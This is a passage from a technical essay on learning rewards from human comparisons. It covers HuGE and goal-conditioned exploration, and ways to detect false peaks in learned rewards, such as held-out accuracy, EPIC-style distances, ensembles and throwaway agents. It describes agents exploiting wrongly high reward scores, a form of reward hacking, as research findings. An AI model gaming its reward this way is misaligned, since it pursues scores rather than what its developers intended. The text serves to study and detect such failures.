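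Suppose the developer sets cell 5 of the corridor as the goal and the agent has visited cells 0 to 4. With the linear fit and α = 1, the selector chooses cell 4 about 64 per cent of the time, and random steps from there soon reach cell 5. The fit therefore guides exploration well at this stage, even though it made the reward-maximising agent fail. After the agent has visited every cell, the selector using the same fit chooses cell 9 in 63 per cent of draws and cell 5 in only 1 per cent. This wastes time, but every walk to cell 9 passes through cell 5 and gives the policy another example of how to get there.

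A false peak can delay the agent much longer if it isn't on the way to the goal. Suppose the agent has to explore from a doorway, but the selector scores a dead end 4 points higher. With α = 1, it chooses the dead end about 55 (e⁴) times as often. If the gap is 10 points, the ratio is about 22,000, and in practice the agent may never get through the doorway. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces the ratio from 22,000 to 2.7, but it also makes correct scores less useful. Errors in HuGE therefore only delay the agent, but the delay grows exponentially with the size of the error.

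### Six simulated tasks

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on two navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. A program supplied the comparisons, using a hand-written reward for each task. One baseline learned a reward from comparisons and maximised it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Another used PPO to maximise the hand-written reward. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over four runs, on a different scale for each task.

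| Task | HuGE | Maximising the learned reward | Maximising the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck round walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle (Bandu) | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

In every task, HuGE clearly beat the agent that maximised the learned reward. However, in the four robot-arm tasks, PPO failed about as badly with the hand-written reward that had generated the labels, so a more accurate reward model would probably not have helped much there. These results show that HuGE explores well, but they provide little evidence about the danger of errors in a learned reward.

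The navigation tasks are better evidence of that danger. PPO did well on both tasks with the hand-written reward but badly with the learned one. Even this comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the agent with the learned reward had a much smaller policy network.

### Labels from people, and two robots

Torne and colleagues also collected human labels for three of the simulated tasks, including 660 for Four Rooms. In their largest trial, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels for the kitchen task, in which a robot arm has to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. People took less than two minutes on average to give 30 labels, so the whole set took about three hours of work.

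The agent learned better from these labels than from the program's. It also did better than an agent trained on 1,670 labels from four people. This suggests that having many casual annotators does little harm, but it doesn't show that variety helps, because the larger group also gave 60 per cent more labels. The annotators were acquaintances of the research team and may have been more careful than anonymous workers.

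The method also worked on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. To teach it to move socks, one annotator gave about 130 labels during training that took 20 hours according to the main text and about 30 according to the appendix. To teach it to draw the letter U, one annotator gave 150 labels over six hours. Both policies began with five imperfect demonstrations. Between attempts, a mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners and a script wiped the drawing board. These trials show that the method is practical with few labels, but not how much of the learning came from the comparisons.

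### A learned reward with three peaks

To test HuGE with poor labels, Torne and colleagues added random noise to the distances the program used to compare states in Four Rooms. The start is about 1.6 units from the goal, and neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent for the two states, about 13 per cent of the program's comparisons between the start and the goal are wrong, as are 36 per cent of those between states half a unit apart.

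A series of maps shows the selector's scores during training with this much noise. The last map has three peaks, only one of which is at the goal. An agent that maximised these scores could climb the nearest peak and stay there. HuGE instead keeps choosing states from all three peaks as targets for exploration. If the peaks are equally high and broad, about a third of these targets are near the goal, and the policy learns routes to all three peaks. The developer then asks for the route to the goal.

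More noise made HuGE slower but did not reduce its final success rate. Torne and colleagues also froze the selector as the agent entered one of the earlier rooms. The agent still reached the last room, although it took longer the earlier they froze the selector. By contrast, when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model in three of their Atari games, new agents exploited it.

However, Four Rooms is an easy test. Its state is just two coordinates, and an agent that sought out rarely visited places without human guidance finished an average of 0.13 from the goal. Random exploration can make up for a poor selector in such a small space, but it would be much less likely to stack blocks in the right order. Also, the three peaks came from wrong labels rather than missing ones, so the maps are only indirect evidence about states no annotator saw.

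### Letting a person pick the target

An earlier method, from *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019), needs even less human input. A person sees the final states of several recent runs and picks the one closest to what they want. That state is the agent's target until the next choice. A network learns to predict how many steps the agent typically takes to get from one state to another, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to minimise the predicted number of steps to the target.

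The network learns these distances from the agent's own runs, where the number of steps between two states is known. Hartikainen and colleagues choose targets only from states the agent has visited, because they consider the learned distance meaningful only for states like those in its training data. HuGE takes the same precaution with its breadcrumbs.

A robot hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees using camera images and ten human choices. Training took eight hours, and the hand did about as well as one trained on a hand-designed reward. In simulated walking and balancing tasks, the method used at most 100 choices among five states, while Christiano and colleagues' method used 750 comparisons of clips. The new method did better in every reported task except the one-legged hopper, but it also used a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm.

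Here a person's mistake changes what the agent is trying to do, at least until the next question. The agent also optimises a learned distance, so errors in that distance can mislead it. For example, the distance is averaged only over runs that reached the target, so a short route that usually ends in a fall still looks good. Hartikainen and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the predicted distances over the whole run, which gives a fall far from the target a large penalty.

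Torne and colleagues compared their selector with using the annotator's chosen states directly, with a program as the annotator. The selector needed about half as many labels because it could rank new states without asking the program again. When the program gave labels only once every 500 runs, three of the four agents without a selector failed. Generalising to unlabelled states therefore helps in HuGE, even though it causes false peaks when an agent maximises a learned reward.

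*GoalLadder* (2025) replaces the person with a vision-language model. The model compares images of visited states with a written description of the task and maintains a ranking of candidate targets. The agent learns to minimise its distance to the highest-ranked one. If the model's comparisons consistently favour the wrong state, the agent will aim for it. HuGE doesn't have this problem because its developer fixes the final goal in advance.

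### Getting back to a visited state

HuGE assumes that the agent can return to the previously visited state it chooses. This is easier when every run begins in the same place, but a robot in a living room begins each attempt wherever the last one ended. In the 2023 follow-up *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues ran HuGE without resets in four simulated tasks. HuGE often chose states that the agent could not reach from its current position, and the agent got trapped.

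The new method, GEAR, estimates how often each pair of current state and possible breadcrumb occurs in the agent's past runs. It discards breadcrumbs whose estimate is too low, then uses the human comparisons to choose among the rest. If none remain, the agent explores at random. GEAR did much better than HuGE in these tests. The results identify a real weakness in HuGE, but they are not an independent replication because the two teams largely overlap. *MENTOR* (2024) addresses a similar problem with an adjustable limit on how far away each intermediate goal can be.

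GEAR also worked on two real robots:

| Task | Labels | Annotators | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving across a furnished room | 453 | 40 | 8 hours |
| Pushing a bowl | 200 | 22 | 1 hour |

Annotators could answer whenever they liked, so the robots didn't have to wait for them. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations, and someone had to free the bowl from a corner roughly every half hour.

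Balsells and colleagues warn that exploration in the real world can be unsafe. The annotators' choices may steer a robot away from a dangerous state after it has visited that state, but neither HuGE nor GEAR has a mechanism to prevent the first visit. A random action beside a staircase is just as dangerous whether or not the robot is maximising a learned reward.

### Whether the policy is unbiased

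Torne and colleagues call the resulting policies unbiased because policy learning does not depend on human feedback. They write that learning converges to the optimal solution even when the feedback is wrong or absent. The feedback does not enter the policy's loss, but it affects which runs the policy learns from, and this can change the policy's behaviour.

Suppose a robot can get a ball onto a shelf by throwing it, which works half the time, or by carrying it, which always works. Exploration produces 90 throws and 10 carries. Hindsight relabelling finds 55 examples of a ball on the shelf, from 45 throws and 10 carries. A policy that imitates these examples throws 82 per cent of the time and succeeds in 59 per cent of attempts, although it could always succeed by carrying. If the robot practised only this goal, each further round would halve the ratio of throws to carries, so the robot would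 eventually learn to carry.

Practising several goals can prevent this improvement. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that hindsight relabelling followed by imitation is equivalent to averaging the policies for different goals, then giving more weight to actions that tend to achieve the goal at hand. The second step improves the policy, but averaging can make it worse. In the paper's example with two goals, the final policies earned about 13 per cent less reward than the initial ones.

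A proof shows that repeating the procedure can make a policy steadily worse, and that neither more data nor a larger network can solve the problem. This is most likely when different goals call for different actions in similar states, particularly if starting states and goals vary widely and actions have random effects. Averaging can help when the goals call for similar actions. Breadcrumbs along a single route to the goal probably do, but a selector with three peaks sends the agent in different directions, which makes harm more plausible.

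Torne and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general statement. A weaker version is well supported: a false peak in the selector doesn't become the policy's objective, and in Four Rooms even heavy label noise did not lower the policy's final success rate. Eysenbach and colleagues also propose a modified procedure that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

More recent work confirms that imitating successful runs has limits. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that such methods need strong assumptions to find the best policy, and may favour lucky outcomes over reliable choices. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) adds that imitation cannot explicitly infer which states are reachable beyond the transitions in its data. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the policy may not learn to go from A to C. HuGE partly avoids this by sending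 the agent to B and exploring from there, which can produce a single run from A to C. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) keeps hindsight relabelling but adds negative feedback when a run misses its original goal.

### Tasks that a goal state cannot describe

The strongest objection to HuGE is that it doesn't work for many tasks people want to teach with comparisons, because the developer has to specify the goal state beforehand. In the corridor, that state is cell 5. The developer can't specify a goal state if nobody knows which state is best, or if the task, such as running fast or performing a backflip, isn't defined by a final state.

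The policy's training also ignores how the agent reaches the goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the most common form of hindsight relabelling: each goal is either achieved or not, and a known function gives the one goal each state achieves. Two runs that put a full cup on the same shelf therefore count as equally successful, even if one carried the cup over a laptop. Even if annotators ranked states with the cup over the laptop lower, the policy would still imitate any run that passed through them and reached the shelf.

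Sometimes the final state does record how the agent got there. In the drawing task, a stray stroke stays on the board, so only a run without mistakes ends in the desired picture. A developer could do something similar for the cup by adding to the state a permanent record of whether the cup had passed over the laptop. But then the developer would be writing down the preference by hand, which comparisons were supposed to replace.

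Goals can also be broader than a single state. A person who wants a cup on a shelf usually doesn't care exactly where it stands or how the robot's arm is bent afterwards. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* therefore relabels runs with sets of states. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead expresses goals in words, for robot policies that follow written instructions. When a group of attempts earns an average reward below 0.8 out of 1, a vision-language model writes new instructions to match what the robot did and judges whether the robot achieved them. These judgements are noisy, especially early in training, so the method limits how much they can contribute to the loss. Instructions can describe more tasks than goal states can, but the policy is again learning from a model's judgement of success, so it can learn to pursue outcomes that the model wrongly judges successful.

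## Whether the failure can be detected before an agent is trained on the reward

Exploration bonuses and pessimism both need a measure of where the learned reward is unreliable, and both can fail if that measure misses a region where the reward is wrongly high. HuGE needs such a measure less, because a wrong score only delays its exploration. The case for using uncertainty to choose comparisons or penalise the agent therefore depends on whether a developer can find the errors before training an agent.

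### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers usually check a reward model on *held-out comparisons*, which they set aside during training. The model's accuracy is the share of these pairs that it ranks as the annotators did. But these pairs come from the labelled region, so they can't reveal errors outside it. In the corridor, the linear and flat fits both rank every pair among cells 0 to 4 correctly, yet they send the agent to different cells. Tien and colleagues' reward models also passed this check and still produced bad policies.

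Held-out accuracy can even miss errors inside the labelled region, if the labels are distorted. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers annotators who notice some differences easily and overlook others. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Annotators prefer B to C 62 per cent of the time because C's fault is obvious next to B. They prefer A to B, and A to C, only 52.5 per cent of the time because A's advantages are hard to see. The majority is right about every pair. But with 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins about 110 times and A only 105, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A. This mistake lowers held-out accuracy by less than two percentage points.

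### Low error and high regret

*Regret* measures how much an agent loses by following the learned reward. If J(π) is the expected true return of a policy π, then

regret(π) = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst),

where J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can get. The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study how regret relates to a reward model's average error on its data distribution. They prove two results that may seem to conflict:

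- If every state and action has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret.
- However low the average error is, there are data distributions for which high regret remains possible.

The results are compatible because "low enough" depends on the data. Suppose the rarest state makes up a share d of the data and the average error is ε. The error in any one state is at most ε/d, since a larger error would push the average above ε on its own. Over T steps, the learned and true returns of any policy differ by at most Tε/d, so the policy with the highest learned return loses at most 2Tε/d in true return. With d = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the limit on this loss is 1,000 points, which is too loose to be useful in the corridor, where the best possible return is 240.

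High regret is possible when a bad policy keeps to states and actions that rarely appear in the data. A reward model that wrongly gives those states and actions the highest scores can still have a tiny average error if it is right everywhere else. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible even when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

In the corridor, a single rarely sampled state can cause the whole loss. Suppose annotators see all ten cells, but cell 9 makes up only 1 in 1,000 of the sampled states. The reward model is right in cells 0 to 8 but gives cell 9 a reward of 9 instead of 1. Its average error over the sampled states is 0.008, on a true reward that ranges from 0 to 5. Only about 1 in 500 random pairs includes cell 9, so held-out accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 pairs has a 14 per cent chance of not including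 cell 9.

In a 50-step run from cell 0, the agent can earn 402 in learned reward by walking to cell 9 and staying there, compared with 240 for staying in cell 5. It therefore goes to cell 9 and gets a true return of 66. The worst possible return is 0, so its regret is (240 − 66) / 240, about 0.73. If cell 9 made up one sample in a million, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would be the same.

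The agent would stay in cell 5 if cell 9's score were less than about 4.1 too high. If cell 9 makes up 1 in 1,000 samples, the average error would have to be below about 0.004 to rule out this mistake. But a developer who doesn't know which states are rare can't work out this threshold.

### Distances from the true reward

Some researchers measure how far a learned reward is from the true one without training an agent. Comparing the scores directly can mislead them, because two rewards can have very different scores and still lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every score leaves the best policy unchanged. *Potential shaping* also leaves it unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. After discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it.

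*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC that ignores these differences. EPIC converts both rewards to a standard form that cancels any shaping, then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

If a reward depends only on the state the agent enters, the standard form subtracts the average reward, and the EPIC distance depends only on the ordinary correlation between the two rewards across states. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification to compare rewards from CLIP with true rewards. The distance depends heavily on which states are included. For the corridor reward that is wrong only in cell 9, it is 0 if the comparison leaves out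 cell 9, 0.08 if cell 9 makes up 1 in 1,000 of the states, and 0.59 if all ten cells count equally, although the agent trained on that reward behaves the same way in all three cases.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss in true return, but the limit is proportional to a factor K, which measures how much more often the optimal policies make a transition than it appears in the chosen distribution. An agent that has settled in cell 9 spends all its time there, so K is at least 1,000 if cell 9 makes up 1 in 1,000 of the states.

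They also built a reward called Mirage to test this weakness. In a simulated maze, Mirage equals the true reward except near one state on the wrong side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with two learned rewards. An agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, expert behaviour | EPIC distance, both mixed | True return of trained agent |
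|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On states from random or expert behaviour alone, Mirage seems closer to the true reward under EPIC than the reward learned from comparisons does, even though an agent trained on Mirage performs very badly. Random behaviour rarely gets past the wall, and the expert has no reason to go near the false peak. The mixture covers more of the maze, and there EPIC correctly measures a large distance between Mirage and the true reward. EPIC also ranked the two learned rewards correctly in every column, so it can be informative when the reward wasn't designed to mislead it.

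EPIC can also be unreliable when a reward depends on both the state the agent leaves and the one it enters. Its standard form then needs scores for impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward's scores for these are unreliable. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022) found that this could make EPIC rank rewards in the wrong order. On a simulated arm, with states from random behaviour, EPIC put a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted directly to reward values (distances of 0.165 and 0.182). But the agents trained on them had true returns of 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD, a modified distance that uses a model of the environment to keep to plausible transitions, ranked these two rewards correctly. It is less reliable where neighbouring transitions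 all have nearly the same reward.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose a family of distances that give upper and lower bounds on regret, and prove that EPIC doesn't bound regret when regret is divided by the range of possible returns. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a STARC distance. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) adapt EPIC to data that contain only a few of the possible transitions. They point out that STARC distances rely on estimates of future reward, so calculating them can take about as much computation as training a policy.

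Calculating any of these distances requires the true reward, so a developer can't use them as a final check. They are useful for testing reward-learning methods on tasks where the experimenter knows the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without a true reward, developers could compare reward models trained in different ways and trust the largest group that agrees. However, models trained on the same comparisons may agree because their data has the same gaps.

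### Disagreement between reward models

A developer can measure ensemble disagreement without knowing the true reward. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses it to detect unfamiliar answers from language models and cites earlier successes in control, vision and language.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving tested whether the reward models in an ensemble disagree most where their errors are largest. They trained one model on a large set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, so disagreement explained at most about 13 per cent of the variation in the errors' ranks.

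Ensemble disagreement didn't help with choosing queries either. In a test with real human labels, Gleave and Irving trained one ensemble on 4,096 comparisons selected for high disagreement and another on 4,096 random ones. The selected comparisons did not significantly improve accuracy. Gleave and Irving note that Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, found that choosing queries by disagreement reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks.

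The difference may come from how the ensembles were built. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every member from the same pretrained language model and suspect that the members were too similar. Robot reward networks often start from random weights, so their disagreement is probably more informative. But disagreement does not reveal errors that all members share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also warns.

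### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also try to judge whether an input resembles the training data, without estimating the error in its reward. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tried this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using a language reward model that scored summaries of texts and was trained largely on English. They made the inputs less familiar by machine-translating the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

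They measured accuracy on human comparisons and *calibration error*, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80 per cent confident on a group of pairs but right on only 60 per cent of them, the gap for that group is 20 points. The last column shows how often their detector rates a random translated input as less familiar than a random English one; guessing would give 50 per cent.

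| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 73% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77% |

Unfamiliar summaries hurt the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar texts did. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which changes the answers a language model writes but not the prompts.

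LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. With moderate changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on normal summaries. Lower confidence means the two summaries in a pair get more similar scores, as one would expect if the learned reward flattens far from the data. The danger then lies just outside the data, where the model is overconfident and an agent arrives first. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores of scrambled summaries level off above or below those of ordinary ones.

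The detector computes an *energy score* from the rewards r₁ and r₂ of the two answers:

−log(e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Higher energy is meant to indicate a less familiar input. The detector was weak even when both the text and the summaries were translated. LeVine and colleagues report an error rate that, by its usual definition, means a threshold passing 95 per cent of the English inputs would also pass about 60 per cent of the translated ones.

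The formula has a more serious problem when it is used to find false peaks. Two answers with rewards of 3 and 1 have an energy of −3.1. If an error raises the better answer's reward to 10, the energy falls to −10, so the pair looks more familiar than before. An agent that looks for high rewards would therefore tend to find answers that pass this test. A detector based on the input itself, such as the classifier in *Rank2Reward*, doesn't have this weakness, though it would flag good new behaviour as well as bad.

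### Training a throwaway agent

A more direct test is to freeze the reward model, train a new agent on it in a simulator and see which states the agent reaches. Ibarz and colleagues did this in Atari games. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes the new agent fail.

One experiment in HalfCheetah varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, with the same number of comparisons. More training made the original agent better but made new agents trained on the learned reward worse. The likely reason is that a well-trained agent produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the labels contain little information about the bad behaviour a new agent starts with. If so, a developer who judges the reward by the original agent's performance could be most confident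 in the reward that works least well for training another agent. In the small environments also tested, more training did not make new agents significantly worse.

One of those environments had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a true reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent rarely entered the outer room, so few labels covered it, and some reward models gave false high scores there. New agents trained on a single reward model sometimes got almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging five independent errors shrinks their spread by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the highest false score also tends to fall.

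McKinney and colleagues scored the new agents with the true reward. A developer can't do that, but can ask annotators to compare a new agent's behaviour with the original agent's. A throwaway agent checked this way is probably the best test available in practice, because it searches for high scores in much the same way as the final agent will. In the corridor, it would find cell 9 even if no test pair contained it.

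A bad reward can still pass the test. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent that prefers A to C and C to B will go to A, as will one that prefers A to B and B to C, so getting B and C in the wrong order matters only when A becomes unreachable. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a similar case in a simple grid, where a learned reward gave substantially wrong values in a new environment but the agent trained on it still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The test may also miss a false peak if the final agent trains longer or explores better than the throwaway one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw repaired rewards fail under longer training in the insulin task, so they advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

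A good reward can also fail the test if reinforcement learning doesn't find the behaviour the reward favours. A developer can tell the two cases apart by comparing learned returns, as Tien and colleagues did.

### What benchmark scores predict

Developers often choose a language reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark of labelled pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores are a good guide for best-of-n sampling. It concludes that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. This makes sense, since best-of-n only chooses among answers the initial model already produces, while reinforcement learning can change the model so that it produces very different ones.

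*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks by training the same 8-billion-parameter language model on each. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, but the other policy's average score collapsed. A developer would not have detected this failure from the benchmark scores or the training curves.

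Two reward models are too few to show how common this is. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60 per cent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims that its scores match training results better than other benchmarks' scores do. Each paper is evaluating its own benchmark, so the comparisons may be biased, but a benchmark plausibly predicts more when its pairs resemble the answers the policy will produce.

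The evidence from robotics is more favourable. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to watch a video of a whole attempt and rate its progress from 1 to 5. It measured the average error of versions from different stages of training on held-out attempts, and used each version to train robot policies on three simulated tasks. Accuracy correlated strongly with the policies' success (r = 0.83). *Robometer* also found, on two simulated tasks, that reward models with better test scores produced better policies.

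Lee and colleagues' setup differs from Tien and colleagues' in ways that should make false peaks less harmful, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues started from policies that had already learned from demonstrations, which probably kept the robots near familiar behaviour. Their reward came once per attempt and couldn't exceed 5, so a robot couldn't collect a false reward at every step or keep raising its score by spinning faster. Their reward models also ranged from untrained to fully trained, and large differences in accuracy are easier to link to success than the small differences between good models. The result therefore supports using held-out accuracy to reject poor reward models when fine-tuning a competent robot. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that starts from scratch and collects a learned reward in every state it visits.
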